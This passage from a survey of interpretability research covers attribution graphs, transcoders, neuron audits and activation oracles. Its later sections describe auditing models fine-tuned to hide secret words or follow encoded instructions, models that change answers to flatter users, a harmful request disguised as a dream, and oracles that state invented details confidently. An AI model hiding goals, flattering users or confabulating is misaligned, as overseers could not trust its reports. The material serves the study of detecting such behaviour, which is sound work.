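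By default, AttriCoT is leave-one-out. Without a penalty, the regression has an exact solution in which each step's weight is how much the log-probability falls when that step is deleted. If a model calculates a result and then repeats it while checking its work, deleting either step may change nothing, so both can score zero. A variant also deletes random pairs of steps, but with 50 steps it tries only 50 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

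The deletions also leave all the other steps unchanged, so an early step that shaped the answer only through later steps can have little direct effect on the answer, and a reader has to trace its influence through the table. The scores measure how the written steps affect the probability of later text. Wei and colleagues don't claim to describe the model's internal reasoning.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the chain of thought off after each sentence, makes the model answer at once, and measures a sentence's contribution as the change in the model's confidence when that sentence is added. Later repetition can't hide a step's effect, because the later text is gone. But the steps are added in only one order, so if the answer needs two steps, the second gets all the credit, and if either is enough, the first does. The method also records whether the model has no answer yet, a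 temporary one or its final one, so it can identify reasoning written after the answer has stopped changing.

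## Replacement models built inside language models, from 2024

ContextCite and SPEX fit surrogates to a language model's output probabilities, so they show which parts of the input mattered but not what the model computed from them. Since 2024, researchers have also trained readable surrogates for the model's internal parts. They replace the original parts with these surrogates and trace how the surrogates produce the next token.

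Replacement models usually replace a language model's MLP layers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, which are small networks that process each token's activation separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that total.

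### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

The neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, are hard to interpret because many are active for unrelated things, such as both cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image classifier. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. They turn an activation x into a long list of numbers f, most of them zero, and rebuild x from that list:

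f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

In this line of work, a feature is one entry of f, not a part of the input. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term is the error and the second keeps few features active at once. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, a step that verbalizers skip by describing the activation in words.

A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains but not how the model got there. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore changed the target. A transcoder has the same form, but x is the input to an MLP layer and the transcoder has to predict the layer's output:

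‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

A transcoder is a surrogate for one layer. On language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

The same concept often appears in many layers in a row, which clutters any account of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder to reduce the clutter. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. With a_k for the features at layer k, the predicted output of layer ℓ is

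ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus the penalty

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where wᵢ is all of feature i's output vectors joined end to end. The tanh function levels off, so features that are already strongly active cost little more if they become stronger. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with averages of 88 and 235 active per token.

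### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by running the language model with the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output. Attention works as usual. Errors build up because each layer receives inputs slightly different from those the transcoder was trained on.

For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. TREPAN's trees matched their networks far more often, but they had only two classes to choose from, rather than a language model's tens of thousands of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still cites the 50% figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter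 model, but that study used its own prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable.

A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any one answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used to rescale activations at their values in the original model. They also add an error term to every MLP output. If the original output is 5 and the features produce 4.2, the error term is 0.8.

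The local model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match doesn't show that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it with any transcoder, however bad. The informative test is to change the activations while keeping the error terms at their old values.

### Attribution graphs

Freezing has another purpose. With attention fixed, only additions and multiplications by constants lie between one feature's output and another's input, so a single number describes the direct effect. An attribution graph shows these effects for one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

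a_s · w_{s→t},

the activation of s times the total weight of all direct routes to t. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation function. If one feature has activation 3 and weight 0.5, and another has activation 2 and weight −0.25, their edges are 1.5 and −0.5, and together they contribute 1.

Such a graph can have millions of edges, so a program prunes it. It takes the absolute edge weights, scales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix A. The total influence along paths of every length is

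A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and usually removes nine nodes in ten. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku had two main routes. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for that pair of digits, and then to a feature for sums ending in 5. On the other, features for the rough sizes of the numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in the original model, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit of 95. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, though adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

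Because attention is frozen, the graphs can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph left out how the model picked the correct date. Error terms can also hide the computation. When a request for malware had scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

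Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, reports that several groups have re-implemented the method, with open software for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

### Interventions on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how other features changed in the original model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The interventions used the same frozen attention patterns as the graphs, which, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, makes direct effects almost certain to match the predictions, so only the indirect effects really test the graphs.

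A broader test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The effects became less similar in later layers, and their sizes diverged more than their directions.

The tests in the case studies were also lenient. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by more than their original activation, and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. The results therefore support the broad outline of a graph better than its individual edges, especially when many layers separate cause and effect.

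### Random networks and practical tasks

A graph's value as an explanation also depends on whether its features reflect what the model learned. Researchers have tested this by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues randomized image classifiers to test attribution maps. The usual summary scores often couldn't show whether an autoencoder had found anything the model learned in training. Random layers may preserve structure already in the text, or they may create structure of their own. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but a good average readability score doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found such features.

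Sparse autoencoders also had weak results on practical tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders did no better than logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. The essay *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and using those concepts to steer the models.

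These results are evidence against the usefulness of sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence about their faithfulness. Logistic regression can use any information in an activation, including information the model never uses, so it can do better on a classification task without revealing anything about the model.

### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

Even with good features, researchers still have to identify which ones matter for an output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can identify them. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its layers. They trained a linear classifier on the features to separate positive from negative movie reviews, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. Then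 they increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured how far its next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

The size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. The correlation for direction was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero.

SHAP may not have caused all of this. It explained the classifier, while the interventions tested GPT-2, which may use the features differently. The set-up also probably caused the failure on direction. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in the baseline sentences. Both sets were random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. The classifier's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

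Xie and Al-Moubayed also used a small neural network as the classifier, so that attribution methods could give different answers. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but at no more than 0.28 with the size of the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

In a further test, they edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. SHAP identified the affected features with an AUC of 0.79 when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, but the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they deleted the only emotional word. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar weakness in attribution methods applied to image classifiers, where the methods missed that the absence of a watermark could matter.

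### The same outputs by a different route

A transcoder that predicts a layer's output perfectly could still compute that output differently from the layer. Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same list. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the difference matters because a transcoder might rely on shortcuts or memorized cases that fail on unfamiliar data. Olah explored a possible remedy called Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the training penalty would include the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's.

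Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, produced a clear case. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table of input combinations and supplied the final answer directly. Removing the second layer's one neuron stops the real network from computing the answer, even though the transcoder makes that layer look unnecessary. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, did find the second step.

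The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it applies to a feature's output vectors joined into one. Leaving aside the tanh, a feature with an output vector of length 1 for each of two layers has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features with one such vector each have a total penalty of 2. With N layers, the penalties are √N and N, so computing everything early gives a lower penalty.

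Language models showed signs of the same thing. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues studied how the model completes a list of verbs in a standard software licence with "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the completion looked like pure memorization. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the completion from "sell" to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a made-up licence, which suggests that the model uses general grammar here. But Lange and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true computation, so the cross-layer graph could be the correct one.

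One reader of Lange and colleagues' work objected that computing an output by a different route matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still be different. The difference matters to someone who wants to edit the model even when the predictions are right, because the graph can't predict the effects of editing a step it leaves out.

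Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object to transcoders more generally. A transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces, so it is hard to relate its features to the weights that do the work. Their method splits the weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ u vᵀ,

where each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds a multiple of u to its output. Training looks for pieces of which only a few are necessary for any token. It must be possible to remove the others in any combination, including combinations that a search has chosen to do the most damage. A lookup table of narrow special cases would fail this test, because its unused entries would interfere when only some of them were removed.

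In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 205 of 10,000 pieces were necessary for an average token. The result was only partly robust, because a longer search for damaging combinations made the outputs useless. The method balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders with standard training, but not when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both for the same objective.

### Reading the neurons directly

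In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire, argued that replacement models are unnecessary because neurons are already readable, and that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the best-known example in 2019, a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that appeared to store a car feature in unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, so the dog neurons weren't storing a hidden car feature.

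The main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different types, but these neurons did not mix unrelated concepts.

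Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining untidiness to neurons that start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

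Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The retrained classifier shows that a network can be readable, but it doesn't show that networks already in use are readable. The Qwen figures are more direct evidence on that question, but they depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job. An accurate label for a neuron also doesn't explain how thousands of neurons work together. The advantage of neurons is that they are the model's own parts, so nobody has to check whether a substitute matches them.

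Independent work supports part of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al., 2026) found that graphs built from neurons can, in some settings, be as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. In late layers, these near-copies accounted for over half of all feature activity.

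The copied neurons were also the most faithful part of the transcoder. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original layer's. The copied neurons alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared both times.

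Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders as a replacement for the MLP layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. But after they trained a linear correction to the output of the most active neurons, the replacement's predictions were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were. The correction is itself a small trained surrogate, so this method does not entirely avoid using one.

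Their other results count against Cammarata's stronger claim. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder when weakly active. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. But Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the original model represents such phrases as separate concepts, so the transcoder may have added a distinction that isn't in the original model.

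### Language models with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs avoids the problem of matching a substitute to a finished model by applying Rudin's advice to language models and making them interpretable from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, a concept layer rewrites the activation as a sum of vectors for named concepts plus a remainder. The score of each possible token y then splits exactly into

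Σ cₖ (eₖ · W_y) + r · W_y,

where cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its vector, r is whatever the named concepts leave out, and W_y is the output weight vector for y. To suppress a concept, a user lowers its cₖ. The names come from a library of over 33,000 concepts, which Guide Labs extracted from millions of documents and used to label a trillion tokens of text.

Steerling-8B also learned to fill in masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data. This avoids the problem Hooker and colleagues found when they masked photographs.

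The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters and reduced performance modestly. This reduction stayed about constant in tests over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Larger models also relied more on the named concepts and less on the remainder.

The exact split covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still determines how strong each concept is, and the formula doesn't show how. If Steerling-8B refuses a request because a concept such as "malware" is active, the concept layer identifies that concept. Finding out what activated it requires tracing the activation back to the input, with the usual difficulties of attribution.

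## Language models trained to answer questions about activations, from 2024

Someone using a replacement model has to label its features and work through a graph of them. A verbalizer can instead take the activations and a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and answer in a sentence. The answer is easy to read but hard to check, because a verbalizer is itself a language model and can also produce a plausible answer from the input text or its own general knowledge.

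### Patchscopes and LatentQA

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presented a method that needs no training, because a language model already turns its own activations into text. To inspect one token's activation h, a program runs the target model on the original prompt and copies h from a chosen layer. It then runs a model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's activation with f(h), and lets the model continue the text. If both runs use the same model, f can leave h unchanged. If they use different models, f can be a learned linear map.

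The second prompt determines what the output describes. "Tell me facts about X", with h in place of X, shows what the model has taken the phrase to refer to. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the output changed across layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great. On twelve tasks about facts and common sense, the method beat linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, on six and did about as well on five of the other six.

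Once h is in place, it is the only information from the original prompt that can reach the output. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the remaining layers can add information. If h represents "France" and the second prompt asks for the capital, the model can answer "Paris" even if h did not contain it.

LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, which gives a model inputs unlike any it was trained on. To create the training data, a commercial language model writes prompts that give the target model some attribute, such as the personality of a pirate, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The verbalizer learns to produce each answer from the question and the target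 model's activations.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on more varied data so that they could answer questions unlike those in training. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the activation h at each placeholder to

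h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the activation from the target model. This keeps v's direction but gives it the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program adds a vector of length 10. Activations from different layers therefore arrive at the same scale, as do differences between two activations. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h completely, as LatentQA does, activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

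The training data consisted of a million examples of three kinds.

| Data | Examples | Task |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer LatentQA's questions about the assistant's instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens before or after those that the activations came from |

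Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply training examples. When Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples, a mixture with context prediction gave better results on most tests than one without it. Training on the full million examples improved results further. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took about 10 hours on one GPU.

The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned copies. In the hidden-word task, researchers had trained each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to hint at one word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals). In another task, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction that appeared in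 its prompt only in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

The earlier methods used procedures that researchers had tuned by hand for each task, while the oracle needed a single question. Prompting methods, such as making the target model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is", performed better than these. The oracle matched or beat the best prompting method on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

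Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned to give risky financial advice. An auditing program that used the oracle's answers averaged 2 points out of 5, the same as when it used an existing method. A score of 2 means that the program identified the topic of the fine-tuning but did not recognize that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and usually answer even when their confidence is low.

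### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle's answer doesn't show which information in the activations it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by forcing the information through a short list of concepts. An encoder turns each activation a into

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b).

The expression in brackets gives the strengths of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder, also a language model, receives only a′ and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts useful for many questions.

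Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on web text cut into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target model processed the first two, and the decoder learned to predict the third from the concepts active in the second. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user. A separate program labeled each concept using the texts that activate it most, a method also used for sparse autoencoders.

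A user can compare the decoder's answer with the active concepts. When Llama 3.1 8B refused 50 harmful requests, its refusals typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. This only weakly supports the decoder's answers, because the same label also includes full stops and references to future events, which occur in all kinds of text.

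A second case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of such cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is independent evidence that these neurons cause it.

The short list can also leave out important information. For one kind of disguised harmful request, removing the concept list more than tripled the decoder's success. The version without the list was also the best at detecting that the model had copied an answer from a secret hint. But when an attacker disguised a harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder with the list identified the request in 50% of cases, while all the methods without concept lists stayed below 30%.

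The labels also don't always show what information the decoder gets from a concept. In one example, the decoder had to identify the gender that the target model assumed, and the relevant concepts for a man were labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Because the encoder and decoder are trained together, a concept can come to carry information that the decoder uses but the label doesn't mention. L2X had a similar problem, because its jointly trained networks could use a black pixel to stand for a class.

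### Models trained to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their training answers from other interpretability methods. They fine-tuned language models to answer three types of question about a target model:

- Which inputs activate a given direction in its activations?
- How does its output change if an activation from another prompt replaces one of its own?
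- How does its output change if part of the input is removed?

An example of the third type is whether the target model would change its answer if the user's message did not include "Hint: B". Like CXPlain, a model trained on such questions learns to predict the effects of occlusion, but it answers in words.

They hypothesized that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it. The table shows results for the first type of question, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. The first score is a language model's rating of how well each description of a sparse autoencoder feature matches the reference description. The second score applies to whole activations, which were not in the training data. It measures how well another model can use the description to predict where the direction is active. Higher is better for both.

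| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target model explained itself much better than the larger Llama did, which supports the hypothesis. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did just as well as the target. The larger Llama also improved a lot when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained a map from the target model's activations to the larger Llama's. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations, which any close relative of the target would also have.

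Another limit is that the reference descriptions may be wrong, because an automated method produced them. The other two types of question don't have this problem, since their correct answers come from experiments on the target model.

### Text inversion and the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer is useful only if it reveals something that its user couldn't get from the input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers do this, using a task that researchers had used to evaluate both Patchscopes and LatentQA. The task asks for six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the input text and the question, without any activations.

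| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3 | Accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The task doesn't require any information about the target model's computation. If the input mentions the United States, a verbalizer can recover those words from the activations (text inversion) and then answer "dollar" from its own knowledge.

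Li and colleagues showed that inversion is enough for this task. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA using activations from the same layer. A good score on the task is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer does more than inversion, although this doesn't prove that LatentQA's verbalizer works that way. Inversion is a greater concern for activation oracles, because 60% of their training examples consist of predicting nearby text.

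Other tests have the same weakness. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B was 84 to 93% accurate on three kinds of classification absent from its training data, where guessing would give 50%. One was identifying a text's language, which is easy for a model that can reconstruct a few of the text's words.

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. In the first version, each person's country and tastes fitted their name. LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, though the verbalizer had never encountered these people. In the second version, they shuffled the facts so that names no longer predicted them, and accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original facts than with the shuffled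 ones that the target model had learned. In a third version, both the names and the facts were made up, and LatentQA and Patchscopes got nothing right.

The reverse experiment is the clearest evidence that verbalizers use their own knowledge. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. LatentQA still answered 12 to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact.

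Another possible explanation for the failures on shuffled and made-up facts is that the activations didn't contain the facts in a usable form. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled facts. Their target models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but scored close to chance when the same questions required a yes or no. Even so, the oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from the open-weight models, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. The input contained only a name, so text inversion can't explain the improvement.

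*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses inversion as a method in its own right. One model reconstructs the input from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. The user can therefore read everything the answer was based on, though the reconstruction may be wrong.

### What hidden words can test

The hidden-word task avoids much of this problem. If every target model processes the same prompt, and the prompt doesn't contain the word, even a perfect reconstruction of the text can't show which word is hidden in a given model. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on activations from the prompt, before the target model had written anything. The oracles were right 22 to 43% of the time, and the paper notes that no method could be right more than 5% of the time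 without activations. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer gave three different answers for three models that had processed identical text but had different hidden words.

The protection is weaker if the activations come from the target model's response. If the model has written that its word grows on trees, a verbalizer could recover that hint and guess "leaf". In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used activations from responses, and their oracle found the word 93% of the time when the target model was giving a hint. Some of these answers may have been guesses based on the hint. But the oracle also did well when the model wrote controlled text without clues, so hints can't explain all of its correct answers.

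The task is also artificial. Fine-tuning a model to hide a single word can change its activations everywhere. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments, a linear probe could identify the hidden word even when the conversation was about something else, although it may have detected differences between the fine-tuned models rather than the word itself. A goal that a model learned in ordinary training might be much harder to find.

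Because the correct word is known, the task can also be used to test whether users can tell good answers from bad ones. Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings were useless. One oracle wrote 100 almost every time. Sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed was more informative. Accuracy rose to between 53 and 65% when the program compared the oracle's probabilities for 20 candidate words, and the more confident half of these answers was right at least nine times in ten. Most of the wrong answers in free text had been words like "secret" or "password", which suggests that the oracles had information that was missing from their written answers. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have a list of candidates to compare.

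### Safety tasks and AObench

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 study by Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models. The answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when Jakkli and colleagues pushed for details, the oracles' answers contained confidently stated but made-up details.

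The oracles performed at or only slightly above chance on three tasks where text inversion couldn't help. When asked to predict the target model's answer to an arithmetic problem, they gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. They couldn't reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to please the user if its written reasoning didn't mention the user. And when a logic puzzle lacked a necessary fact, they couldn't identify what was missing.

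The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to revise its work. But when Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, most of the correct answers only repeated words near the tokens being examined. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles answered mainly from their own training. They were more useful for choosing between plausible explanations and for detecting small artificial changes to activations that did not yet show in the text.

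Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think such results partly understate what the oracles can do. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, which produced an AUC of 0.83. The number of activations also matters. For explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than the same language model got from the full text. Neither the tendency to answer "No" nor the number of activations explains why the oracles repeated the same numbers in arithmetic.

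Bauer and colleagues also changed the training in four ways. The most effective change was to replace LatentQA's questions with new ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It split a target model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that the text of the first part didn't answer but the first part's activations might. The other changes were to use five neighbouring layers at once, use text that the target model had generated, and double the strength of the injected activations.

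To measure the results, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests on which a score of 0 means chance performance. It includes the hidden-word task, tests for vague and invented answers, and a test that supplies identical tokens with different earlier text. In another test, the oracle predicts what the target model would answer if its reasoning were interrupted. The new questions raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all four changes together raised it to 0.435.

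Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and say the main improvement is that the oracles are easier to use. The oracles they trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. They also trained a model on the same objective but gave it the full preceding text instead of activations. It did about as well as the oracle, though they were too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds, an oracle may add little for someone who has the full text and a copy of the target model.

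### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's own activations, as an auditor who suspects the model of hiding something might do, can make the oracle worse at finding the secret. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, trained an oracle on each copy's activations, and asked the oracles to name the hidden words. The table shows how often the oracles succeeded on copies fine-tuned to give helpful hints, with no ordinary conversations in the fine-tuning data.

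| Oracle's training activations | Word found |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 35% |

When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model mostly missed "leaf" but gave "moon" a much higher probability. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The oracles still contained the information, since a linear probe could find the word inside them. Removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 partly restored the correct answers, so the oracles were failing to turn the information into words.

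The likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the hidden word's trace, which was present in nearly every training activation but was irrelevant to the correct answers. The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiments covered only one base model. Still, the results favour Karvonen and colleagues' procedure of training the oracle on the original model and then applying it to the fine-tuned copy.

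### Controls for a convincing test

Jakkli and colleagues recommend that future evaluations include, as standard checks, a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve. The other results suggest several more checks.

| Control | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Give an ordinary copy of the model the full text and the question | The answer was available from the text |
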